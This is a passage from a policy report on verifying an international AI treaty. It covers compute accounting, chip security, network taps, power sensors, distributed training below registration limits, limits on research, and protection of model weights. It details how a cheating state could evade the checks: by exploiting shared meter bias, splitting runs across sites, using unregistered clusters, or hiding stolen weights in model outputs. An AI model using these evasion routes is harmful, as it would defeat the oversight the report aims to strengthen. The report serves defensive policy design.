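Some errors shrink relative to the total as readings accumulate. Suppose the site's daily total is typically wrong by 3,000 chips' work, and errors on different days are unrelated. High and low readings then partly cancel, so the typical error in the running total grows only with the square root of the number of days. After ten days, the error is about 9,500 chip-days (3,000 × √10), while a secret job on 3,000 chips has used 30,000. After 100 days, the error is 30,000 chip-days and the job has used 300,000. Random noise in a power meter behaves like this, and so do unrelated errors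 in the meters of different servers.

Errors that all the readings share do not cancel. If every meter reads 3 per cent low, or if the verifier underestimates by 3 per cent how efficiently the company can train, the total is still about 3 per cent off after a year. A company that knew this could use 3,000 chips in secret all year and perform nearly 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Whether other errors cancel can depend on when the verifier measures. Meta found that its speed in training Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, which evens out if the verifier measures at all hours but not if it always measures at noon.

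The shared errors matter most, because a cheat can plan around them. A verifier could reduce them by running known jobs on the same type of chip and comparing the readings. But if the chip's maker is helping the cheat, the chips may contain hidden features that make them behave differently during a test.

### The six layers

So far, the verifier has relied on measurements from equipment that the other side may control. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification so that the verifier doesn't have to trust any single source. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if it worked fully, could answer all four of the verifier's questions on its own. The table summarises their assessment.

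| Layer | What it observes | Margin of error | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Code, weights and data inside the chip | Potentially the smallest, if nobody has tampered with the chip | Limited versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Larger the further the tap is from the chip | Needs new hardware and methods of analysis |
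| Analog sensors | Power, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Significant, and small jobs can hide in it | Needs better models of workloads, and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblowers | What staff choose to report | Unknown | Possible at short notice |
| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | Unknown | Possible at short notice |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | Unknown | Already established |

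Chip security features come closest to direct observation. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could issue a signed certificate for every job. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run a program on their combined secret data without showing it to each other. Each encrypts its data so that only an agreed program on a particular chip can read it. The chip runs the program in isolation and signs the result. A verifier could use this to run secret tests on a secret model.

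The weakness of this method is that the party being checked owns the chip. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a security-certified feature of an Intel chip in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities revealed in comparable Intel and AMD technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware faults after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The chip's designer may also be on the side being checked, in which case the verifier has to establish that the design contains no back door.

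Network taps are separate devices that copy data as it moves between chips or servers. They could be fitted to existing equipment, and both sides could inspect them. A tap on each chip would reveal the most, but connections between chips carry around a terabyte a second and are often proprietary. Connections between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes a second, but taps there would miss data that passes between chips inside a server. At that speed, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record a random sample. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such recordings that a cluster ran only its declared job.

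*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes placing the taps where the data centre connects to the outside world. The taps would hash everything that enters or leaves, and the company would later have to produce the matching data for any hashes the verifier picked. They would also scramble the timing and technical labels of messages, where a cheat could hide information. This should make it hard to get the results of a secret job out, though it would not stop the job from running. The method also depends on guards or cameras to ensure no other cable leaves the building. The taps are only a design so far, but their inventors think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

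Analog sensors are the least intrusive of the technical layers, but a verifier might need one for every AI chip to keep their error small, which would mean making and installing millions. One per server rack would be cheaper and less precise. Sensors also can't show that a reported result is genuine, so this layer includes re-running work on a trusted cluster.

The three layers based on people work much as they do in the search for secret sites, but staff at a declared site can also check the company's account against what they know. An engineer might notice that the transcript describes a training method her team never used. A large project gives the verifier many people to ask. Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4. Projects could need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

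Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", which seems too generous for the last three. A state that assigns a secret job to a dozen loyal people weakens all three at once. If each of the three had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing the job, together they would have an 88 per cent chance, but if they all succeed or fail for the same reason, the chance remains 50 per cent.

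### The weakest check and the divided violation

An extra layer of verification helps only against the violations it can detect. Better network taps at declared data centres do not raise the chance of catching a party that builds an undeclared one, so the regime as a whole remains about as effective as its weakest check.

This weakest-link rule assumes that a cheating government knows the odds of detection and cares only about them. Baker and colleagues point out that practical considerations may lead it to choose a riskier option. A government that already has 100,000 declared chips might prefer to misuse 3,000 of them rather than build a secret data centre, even if the misuse is more likely to be detected. Checks on declared sites are therefore worth improving even while the search for undeclared ones is weaker.

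The rule also doesn't account for violations split between sites. Suppose each check reliably detects 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP or more, but nothing less. A cheat could do 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on spare capacity at a declared site and another 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> at a hidden one. If it can combine the work into one model, it will have exceeded the limit by 20 per cent without triggering either check.

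Baker and colleagues would design each check to detect half the limit, because if a cheat divides 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP between two places, at least one part must be 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP or more. They would halve the threshold again when dividing the two checks into four questions, so the threshold for each question would be a quarter of the limit. To detect a ten-day secret run at the example site, compute accounting would have to explain all but 1.5 per cent of the activity if the threshold is half the limit, and all but 0.75 per cent if it is a quarter.

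Even that may not be enough if a state has many declared sites. Ten sites with 300 unexplained chips each add up to the same 3,000, although each gap looks small, so a verifier would have to add up the unexplained activity across the whole state. Shavit makes a similar point about companies that collude, and suggests treating them as one large owner. Adding sites together works well if their errors are unrelated, because the errors partly cancel, but a 3 per cent bias shared by every site remains in the total.

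### Tests and pilots

Confidential evaluation has been piloted. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used existing Confidential Computing features to run safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Such a pilot can show that the method is practical between willing partners, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to fail against a state that controls the hardware and wants to defeat them.

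Recent work on power sensors has focused on telling training from inference. Thousands of chips work in step during training. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, describes sites that run near full power for days or months but can drop to 20–25 per cent and recover within seconds. Power use during inference varies irregularly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which training peaked about 3 per cent below the processors' maximum rated power, and inference about 21 per cent below.

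These differences are easy to see when a whole site switches between inference and training, but they are much less useful for finding a small job. By those figures, if 3,000 of 100,000 chips switched from inference to training, the combined peak power of all 100,000 would rise by only about 0.7 per cent. Ordinary changes in customer demand could easily mask that.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for a regular rhythm in a data centre's power use as a sign of training. Each training step makes the power rise and fall, about 0.9 times a second in one example, while the paper's model of inference has no such rhythm. The workloads are mathematical models, with most of the training figures taken from earlier work by Ko and Zhu, so the test depends on the assumption that real inference also lacks this rhythm. Filtering out power variations near the rhythm's frequency would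 remove the signal.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead measures the electric current of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, during training, inference and non-AI work. Some of the recordings include periods of training hidden inside declared inference, which is the kind of cheating that these checks need to catch. But hidden training is easier to detect with a sensor on one chip than with a meter on a rack, which measures the combined current of many chips. Baker and colleagues also warn that classifying workloads cannot fully answer any of the verifier's four questions. Knowing that chips are training does not reveal which model they are training or on what data.

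Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two larger tests now under way, but gives no detection rates or false alarm rates for either. Amodo, the engineering firm that supplied the sensors for the H200 measurements, is building a system to re-run declared work on a rack of H200s, using network taps and the scoring method from *DiFR*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team is trying to defeat them. That team also controls the test plan, which makes Lucid's test more informative for a treaty than Amodo's, and it publishes the results, including failures.

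Other devices remain proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that one version of a secure processor attached to each AI chip could probably be designed and tested in under two years. By Baker and colleagues' count, grants for research on such devices in 2024 totalled $4.1 million, roughly the price of 130 H100s.

The same 2024 study favours a simpler proposal that does not require anyone to classify workloads. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. Enough data could pass between them to answer customers' questions, but not enough to train one model efficiently across many groups. The 3,000 unexplained chips would then be much less of a problem, because they could not easily work together. But a single group could still train a model on its own. At 40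 per cent utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 23 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in about seven and a half months.

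## Small clusters: distributed training and research experiments

Inspectors know where each group of 128 chips is in a declared data centre, but the MIRI draft treaty would not require anyone to report a cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Such a cluster is also far too small to detect with satellites or power records. Clusters of this size could undermine an agreement in two ways. A developer could use distributed training, connecting many of them over the internet to train a model above the legal limit. Researchers could also use a single small cluster for experiments that lead to a better training method, which would let anyone who learned it train a dangerous model with less compute.

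### Training over the internet

When several sites train one model, each can keep a full copy of the weights and train on a different part of the data. After every step, the sites exchange their proposed weight changes, average them and update all the copies. Inside a data centre, cables carry these changes at hundreds of gigabits a second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about eight days at home speeds. Training that model took roughly 235,000 steps, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

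Engineers have found ways to send much less data between sites. With DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each site can take up to 500 training steps on its own before the sites exchange results, with only a small loss in quality. Developers also compress the changes to the model before sending them. Both methods waste some compute, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and the compressed changes are less exact. The waste grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight affects the model as much as cutting its training compute by a third. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre.

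*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the largest run of this kind so far, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). An average of 17 sites contributed at any time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, and exchanging data took only 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing. On standard tests the model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way and released in 2023. A rival company, 0G Labs (2026), claims to have trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. But a model with more weights does not necessarily take more compute to train, since compute also depends on the amount of training data.

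A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for each token. This gives about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for Covenant-72B, or half the MIRI draft's limit. *Agora* (2026) reports a smaller run on much weaker hardware. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as training on H100s in one place. By the same estimate, it took 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so it would have needed advance approval under the MIRI draft.

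In late 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the leading models. Epoch AI thinks such runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute, but doubts that they will catch up with the leading models this decade, because it expects the organisers to run short of chips. It thinks the technical obstacles can be overcome.

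Even if this forecast is right, a network could break the MIRI draft's limit while remaining far behind the leading models, because that limit is 500 times lower than the compute used for Grok 4. A government can also obtain chips that a volunteer project could not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling up, inspectors could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs physically. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from large companies that link several of their own data centres. The company networks are a smaller problem because each site is big enough to find.

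### MIRI's registration rule and its revision

To cover distributed training, the MIRI draft requires owners to register any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job over any network. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose 25 gigabits a second because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre.

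That figure now gives little protection. In the 70-second exchanges that Lidin and colleagues measured, each site downloaded at no more than 500 megabits a second, so even 20 sites together stayed well below 25 gigabits a second. Such a network would still be illegal because its chips work together, but inspectors who found one small cluster might not be able to prove that it belonged to a network.

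*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates what a secret project could achieve with clusters below the registration limit. MIRI summarised the results in April 2026, and the full report followed in May. Rahman assumed connections of 100 megabits a second and a run of up to two years. A run that long would be worthwhile only if a treaty slowed progress. At today's pace, he puts the longest worthwhile run at about four and a half months.

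| Limit to be broken | Unregistered clusters needed | Cost of hardware | Compute for an equally good model in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

The last column shows how much quality the project loses by using small clusters. They have too little memory for a model of the ideal size, so the project has to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. A network costing $3.8 billion could break a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but a single data centre could train about as good a model with a fifth of the compute.

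The figures for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP are the most reliable, because training Covenant-72B has already used half that amount. Rahman based his main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so the figures for thousands of clusters are a long extrapolation. He is confident that distributed training can break the proposed limits, but much less confident in the exact numbers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Some of his assumptions, such as an unlimited supply of good training text, also favour the secret project.

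MIRI responded by adding a memory limit to the registration rule. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster could stay below the limit on computing power and still hold a large model. Owners would now also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. In Rahman's simulation, this cuts the largest model that an unregistered cluster can hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion, and a project would need about five times as many clusters to produce an equally good model. MIRI announced in April that the change "nearly doubles the cost" of a secret run, but the increase in the full report is about 50 per cent for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

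### Why more clusters are harder to keep secret

Each extra cluster needs premises, electricity, equipment and people to install and repair it. Any of those people might report it, and investigators might notice the purchases in financial records. Inspectors who find one cluster may find evidence there that leads them to the others. If each cluster has an independent 1 per cent chance of discovery each year, a project with 34 clusters has about a 50 per cent chance of at least one being discovered over two years. With 170 clusters, the chance is 97 per cent.

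But the extra protection disappears at the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Two clusters are enough to pass it, and on the same assumption they have only a 4 per cent chance of discovery in two years. The memory rule does not affect them, because neither has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. MIRI judged that a distributed project was highly unlikely to stay secret, but its post described a project with tens of thousands of sites, several times more than the largest run in the table needs.

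Counting chips has the same weakness. The AI Futures Project's estimate implies that the United States and China, searching together, would fail to locate about 300,000 existing chips. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 75,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of that number, and these would be hard to gather from scattered stocks. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would need about 540.

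Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. He rates the memory limit and short-notice inspections as moderately effective against both, and rewards for whistleblowers as highly effective against private groups but not very effective against states. He advises against having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, because a capable project could easily evade this monitoring. He also advises against slowing everyone's internet connection, because that would burden the whole population.

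Governments could also lower the size at which owners must register a cluster. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists this as an option but notes that it would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. The existing rule will become more intrusive anyway as chips improve. A single server with eight B200s has the computing power of about 18 H100s and more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a university department that bought one would already have to register it.

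### Experiments that fit on eight chips

A secret training run just above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might do little harm today, since many existing models used more compute. A method that did with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP what now takes 10<sup>26</sup> would be much more serious, so the MIRI draft also restricts research on such methods. This restriction is hard to verify because much of the research needs very little compute, as Barnett (2025) found in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

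Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He chose these models because they were among the best with public weights and their developers had described the training in detail. Each innovation was either used in these models or their predecessors, or had inspired a method that was. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments. The inventors of the transformer, for example, used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on one machine with less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation to develop because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing them could still require many chips for a short time.

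A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained with about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 and would perform 10<sup>21</sup> operations in under four days at 40 per cent utilisation. The MIRI draft would not require anyone to register such a cluster or seek approval for a training run of that size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls clusters this small "effectively undetectable", since no known method could reliably find them all.

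Barnett's estimates could be too low, because published papers leave out failed experiments and other researchers often use much more compute later to confirm that a method works in large models. They could also be too high, because researchers under a cap would economise, for instance by running a few chips for longer. The compute behind new innovations has been growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the typical innovation would take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a cap on compute would obstruct far more research than it would have in the past.

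### Methods that pay off only at scale

Barnett's count gives all 36 innovations equal weight. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much individual methods contributed, and found that a few account for most of the progress. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They then removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced compute less than tenfold in small models, even including the switch to the transformer from the older LSTM design. Adding other methods from published studies brought the total to less than 100-fold.

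Much of the remaining gain seems to appear only in larger training runs. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they trained the models to higher performance. If the trend continued to the training budgets typical of 2023, the advantage would be about 350-fold. Developers also learned to balance model size better against the amount of training data, which saved another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains the team could reconstruct. But the team trained no model with more than 29 million weights, so the 350-fold figure is mostly extrapolation.

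If the pattern is real, a secret laboratory with eight chips is less dangerous than Barnett's count suggests. It could not fully benefit from the most valuable methods, and it might not recognise them, because a method that works very well in large runs can look ordinary in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. The transformer does not fit this argument well. It is the clearest example of a method that improves with scale, yet its inventors showed its value on a machine slower than one H100.

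*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because their runs were getting larger. An agreement that capped training would give them a reason to look for methods that help small runs, and Barnett thinks such a shift is plausible. The historical record is not enough to test this explanation, because compute was growing quickly throughout the period.

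### How inspectors could verify limits on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers three kinds of violator. The table shows which of its 28 mechanisms look most useful against each.

| Violator | What the verifier knows at the start | Most useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret state project | Possibly nothing, not even that the project exists | Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies |
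| Established AI company | Who its researchers are and where it does its computing | Automated review of its code and of how people use its models |
| Academics or small groups acting alone | Perhaps some names | Monitoring of publications, and legal penalties |

Established companies are the easiest to check because they would have to declare themselves. An AI program could scan all of a company's code and experiment records and report only signs of restricted research, so that inspectors would not see its trade secrets. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the program. Similar software could screen requests to AI models and the models' answers for signs that people are getting help with forbidden research.

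Academics acting alone may publish their results on principle, which would make them easier to find than a state project. Many others would stop work once it became illegal, and investors would withdraw funding. The paper's rough estimate, which it calls speculative, is that a ban would reduce research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level.

Inspectors could also check large training runs for methods developed in secret. A hidden team might test a new method on a few chips, but would want a much larger cluster to make full use of it, and most large clusters would be declared. Before each large run, the developer would submit its code, and inspectors would confirm that every method in it was already known or had no bearing on frontier AI. Suppose a secret team learns to train models five times as efficiently. The team could make 100 hidden chips do the work of 500, but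 the review would prevent it from making 10,000 declared chips do the work of 50,000. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a method that saves a factor of five in a large run may save much less on 100 chips, so the review would prevent even more of the benefit.

The verifier would still have to plan for some progress. After corresponding with the drafters of the MIRI treaty, Rahman assumed that training methods would improve by 50 per cent a year even with research restrictions. The compute needed for a dangerous model would then fall tenfold in about six years, compared with about two at today's rate, which MIRI's draft assumes is threefold a year. Governments would have more time to adjust the limit, but the verifier would need to detect ever smaller hidden clusters.

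### When AI systems do the research

Whistleblowers and interviews are useful because advanced AI research depends on people with rare skills. This may change before any agreement takes effect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI systems will do a substantial share of the research by then, and perhaps all of it. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but few or no human experts. A project with ten staff instead of 100 would also be much less likely to have a whistleblower. Running the model takes relatively few chips, so one small cluster might be enough to run both the model and the experiments it devises.

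Automation would help the verifier in one respect, because reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading a scientist's messages. On declared chips, inspectors could do this continuously, or allow data centres to run only models from an approved list. An agreement might also try to stop developers from training models that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of the training data. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks a particular ability, so inspectors could not be sure that an approved model was incapable of research. None of these measures would affect a model running on hidden chips.

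It is unclear how much automation would speed up research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that if the most valuable methods help only in large runs, even a sudden, large improvement in algorithms would bring limited gains until developers had enough compute to use them. A cap on training would then hold back automated researchers too. But if there are good methods for small runs that people have not looked for, AI systems could search for them on hardware that no inspector can find. Public evidence does not show how much a shortage of compute limits research at the leading companies today.

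### The cost to privacy and legitimate science

Some checks on research would treat computer scientists much like people who work on nuclear weapons. Inspectors could install monitoring software on researchers' work computers, require researchers to work in secure rooms without their phones, and review papers before publication. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret by default, whereas computer scientists often publish their code while still working on it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that, without safeguards, governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

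Lie detection, one of the 28 mechanisms, would also lead to false accusations against honest researchers. Suppose inspectors test 20,000 researchers, 20 of whom are breaking the rules, with a method that catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. They would flag 18 violators and about 1,000 innocent people. Real lie detectors may do worse, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

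It would also be hard to decide which research to forbid. A method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train may do the same for a medical one, and researchers often cannot predict where their work will lead. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, presented it mainly as a better way to translate text, and a reviewer who read the research plan in advance would have had little reason to stop the work. A ban broad enough to cover the next such invention would also cover a lot of ordinary computer science.

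Careful design could reduce some of these drawbacks. Software could do most of the reviewing and refer only suspicious cases to a person. An agreement could require inspectors to persuade an international judge, whom the host state had agreed to appoint, before they searched a laboratory or someone's files. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, although no member has ever demanded one.

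## Copies of model weights

Limits on training and research are meant to prevent anyone from building dangerous models. If one exists anyway, the verifier also has to worry about copies of it. Training a model like Grok 4 would occupy 100,000 H100s for about five months, but the result is a file that anyone with access can copy in hours and run on a few chips. Once a dangerous model exists, a state may need only a very small hidden project to do serious harm, rather than the large one it needed before.

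### From a training run to a file

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has 1.05 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a model of that size is a 1.05-terabyte file, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection would send in about 2.3 hours. Sixteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the whole model with 230 gigabytes to spare. They cost about $500,000, compared with $3 billion for 100,000 chips. The MIRI draft treaty would not require their owner to register them.

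The example leaves out factors that affect how useful the copy would be. A running model needs working memory for the text it is processing, and long documents or many simultaneous users could fill the spare 230 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s usually sit in two servers, and a slow connection between them would slow the model down. But an owner can store each weight in half a byte, with some loss of quality, which would shrink the file to 525 gigabytes and let it fit on one server with eight H100s.

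The example also omits how many people one copy could serve, which is about 150 if 16 H100s run at an assumed utilisation of 10 per cent and each person receives five tokens a second. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, or 2.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> for this model, so the chips would produce about 750 tokens a second. The assumed utilisation is lower than in training because chips spend more time fetching weights from memory when they generate text. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token and would be faster.

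### What a limit on hidden chips still achieves

The table compares what a hidden stock of chips could do with a copy of this model and how long the same chips would need to train a model like Grok 4.

| Hidden H100s | Copies they can run | People served at once | Time to perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 150 | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 62 | 9,300 | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 625 | 94,000 | 4 years |
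| 100,000 | 6,250 | 940,000 | 146 days |

Some harms need many running copies. A service with 100 million customers, of whom 1 per cent were active at any moment, would need about 107,000 H100s. A state that wanted to automate much of its AI research, or to flood another country with personalised propaganda, would also want as many copies as it could run. A verifier that kept every hidden stock below 1,000 chips would not stop such projects completely, but it would limit them to about 62 copies of this model.

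One copy may be enough for other harms. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon or plan a single cyberattack can do so on 16 chips. A verifier would have to be able to find 16 hidden chips to catch such uses, so it makes little difference whether it can find 10,000 or 1,000.

The number of people who have the file still matters. If each holder has an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of using it in a serious attack, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 per cent with ten holders and 63 per cent with 1,000. Slowing the spread of a leaked model can therefore be worthwhile even when nobody can reverse the leak.

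### Unreleased, stolen and published weights

What a verifier can do depends on how far the weights have already spread.

| Situation | Who may have the weights | What a verifier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Never released | The developer | Monitor the data centres that hold them and what leaves those data centres |
| Stolen or secretly kept | Unknown | Search for hidden chips and follow up tips |
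| Published | Anyone | Look for large-scale use and large amounts of further training |

If a model's weights have never left the developer's servers, the verifier knows where to look. Otherwise, overseeing every copy in use would require knowing about all the inference in the world. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests using strong security to keep the weights in a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

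Theft removes this advantage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, although intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a company that noticed might not announce it. A stolen model could also be more dangerous than a published one of equal ability, because its developer may have relied on filters that run on its own servers instead of removing dangerous material from the training data, as a developer that plans to publish can do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could also strip out safeguards built into the weights and distribute an unrestricted version.

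A treaty verifier must also consider that a state might promise to delete a model, or to keep it only at monitored sites, and secretly retain a copy. Good security against theft does not prevent this, because the state runs that security itself.

Once a developer publishes the weights, the verifier can no longer control who has them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting spread of risk as irreversible and the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove. It recommends acting before release, for instance by filtering training data, and developing tools to trace harmful models already in circulation. An agreement could also require approval before publication. A verifier could easily detect unapproved publication, but too late to prevent the spread.

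Keeping a model's weights secret protects only the capabilities that the best published model lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that closed models are more capable on average, but their lead in months is harder to estimate. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Since DeepSeek and some other leading Chinese developers publish their weights, six months is a rough guide to how far open models lag, though the estimate was about countries and is now a year old.

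If open models stay about six months behind closed ones, securing a new closed model delays the spread of its capabilities by about that long. If an agreement halted large training runs, open models would stop catching up, and the best closed weights would remain worth stealing for years.

### Keeping weights inside the data centre

The most demanding plan for protecting weights is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft written with security staff from leading AI companies. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND defined in 2024. At this level, a laboratory could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The attack considered in the draft involves the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. One billion dollars is a third of the price of 100,000 H100s, so a state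 might well find it cheaper to steal a model than to train one.

Under the draft, the laboratory's network would have no outside connections. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of that network that run only approved software. Staff would undergo intensive vetting and work in pairs in the most sensitive areas. Secure buildings and chips take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues hope to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029. They don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Current protection is much weaker in places. Some developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

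Encryption could make stolen weights useless on their own. Baker and colleagues mention a scheme in which every copy of the weights is encrypted and only chips with built-in monitoring can decrypt it. A thief would also need one of those chips, which would record or block any forbidden use.

Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and that the security claims for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. The weights must also be unencrypted inside the chip while it computes, so an attacker with access to the hardware could try to extract them. Under a treaty, a state that trained a model on ordinary chips could also encrypt one copy for the inspectors and keep another. The scheme would be much more convincing if monitored chips had encrypted the model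 from the start of training.

Another option is to limit how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that caps the outgoing flow from a weight enclave, so that removing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. A cap of about 33 kilobytes a second would stretch the transfer of the 1.05-terabyte file to a year. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that cap would allow 8,300 tokens a second, the full output of 11 copies of the model.

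Such a cap might suit a laboratory that uses its best model mainly for its own research, because researchers could keep most of the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and send out only the results. It would not suit a popular chatbot. If a million people each receive five tokens a second, the service sends out 20 megabytes a second, and its answers add up to the size of the model in under 15 hours. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would also make the cap less effective, cutting the time needed to send them out from a year to six months.

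A cap on network traffic also would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the laboratory. The draft standard allows larger transfers only on encrypted storage devices, so the laboratory would have to guard those devices and search people who leave.

### Checking a model's answers for leaked weights

Someone who has taken over a server running a public model could hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking for this by re-running a random sample of answers on a separate, trusted server. As with checks on declared inference, a mismatch may mean that someone has tampered with the answer, but rounding differences also cause mismatches.

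The check takes fairly little computation. The trusted server can process a finished answer all at once, which is typically three to ten times faster than producing it word by word. The check also needs only a small sample of messages. If a service sends out a terabyte a day in two-kilobyte messages, and 1 per cent of them contain hidden data, re-running one message in 5,000 would catch about 1,000 of the messages with hidden data each day.

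Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that the check would cut the information an attacker could hide by more than 99.5 per cent. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. For the chatbot with a million simultaneous users, the same reduction would lengthen the theft from 15 hours to about four months. Either delay is useful while open models are only six months behind, because the stolen model would be nearly out of date by the time the thief had it. Such delays are much less useful under an agreement that has stopped progress.

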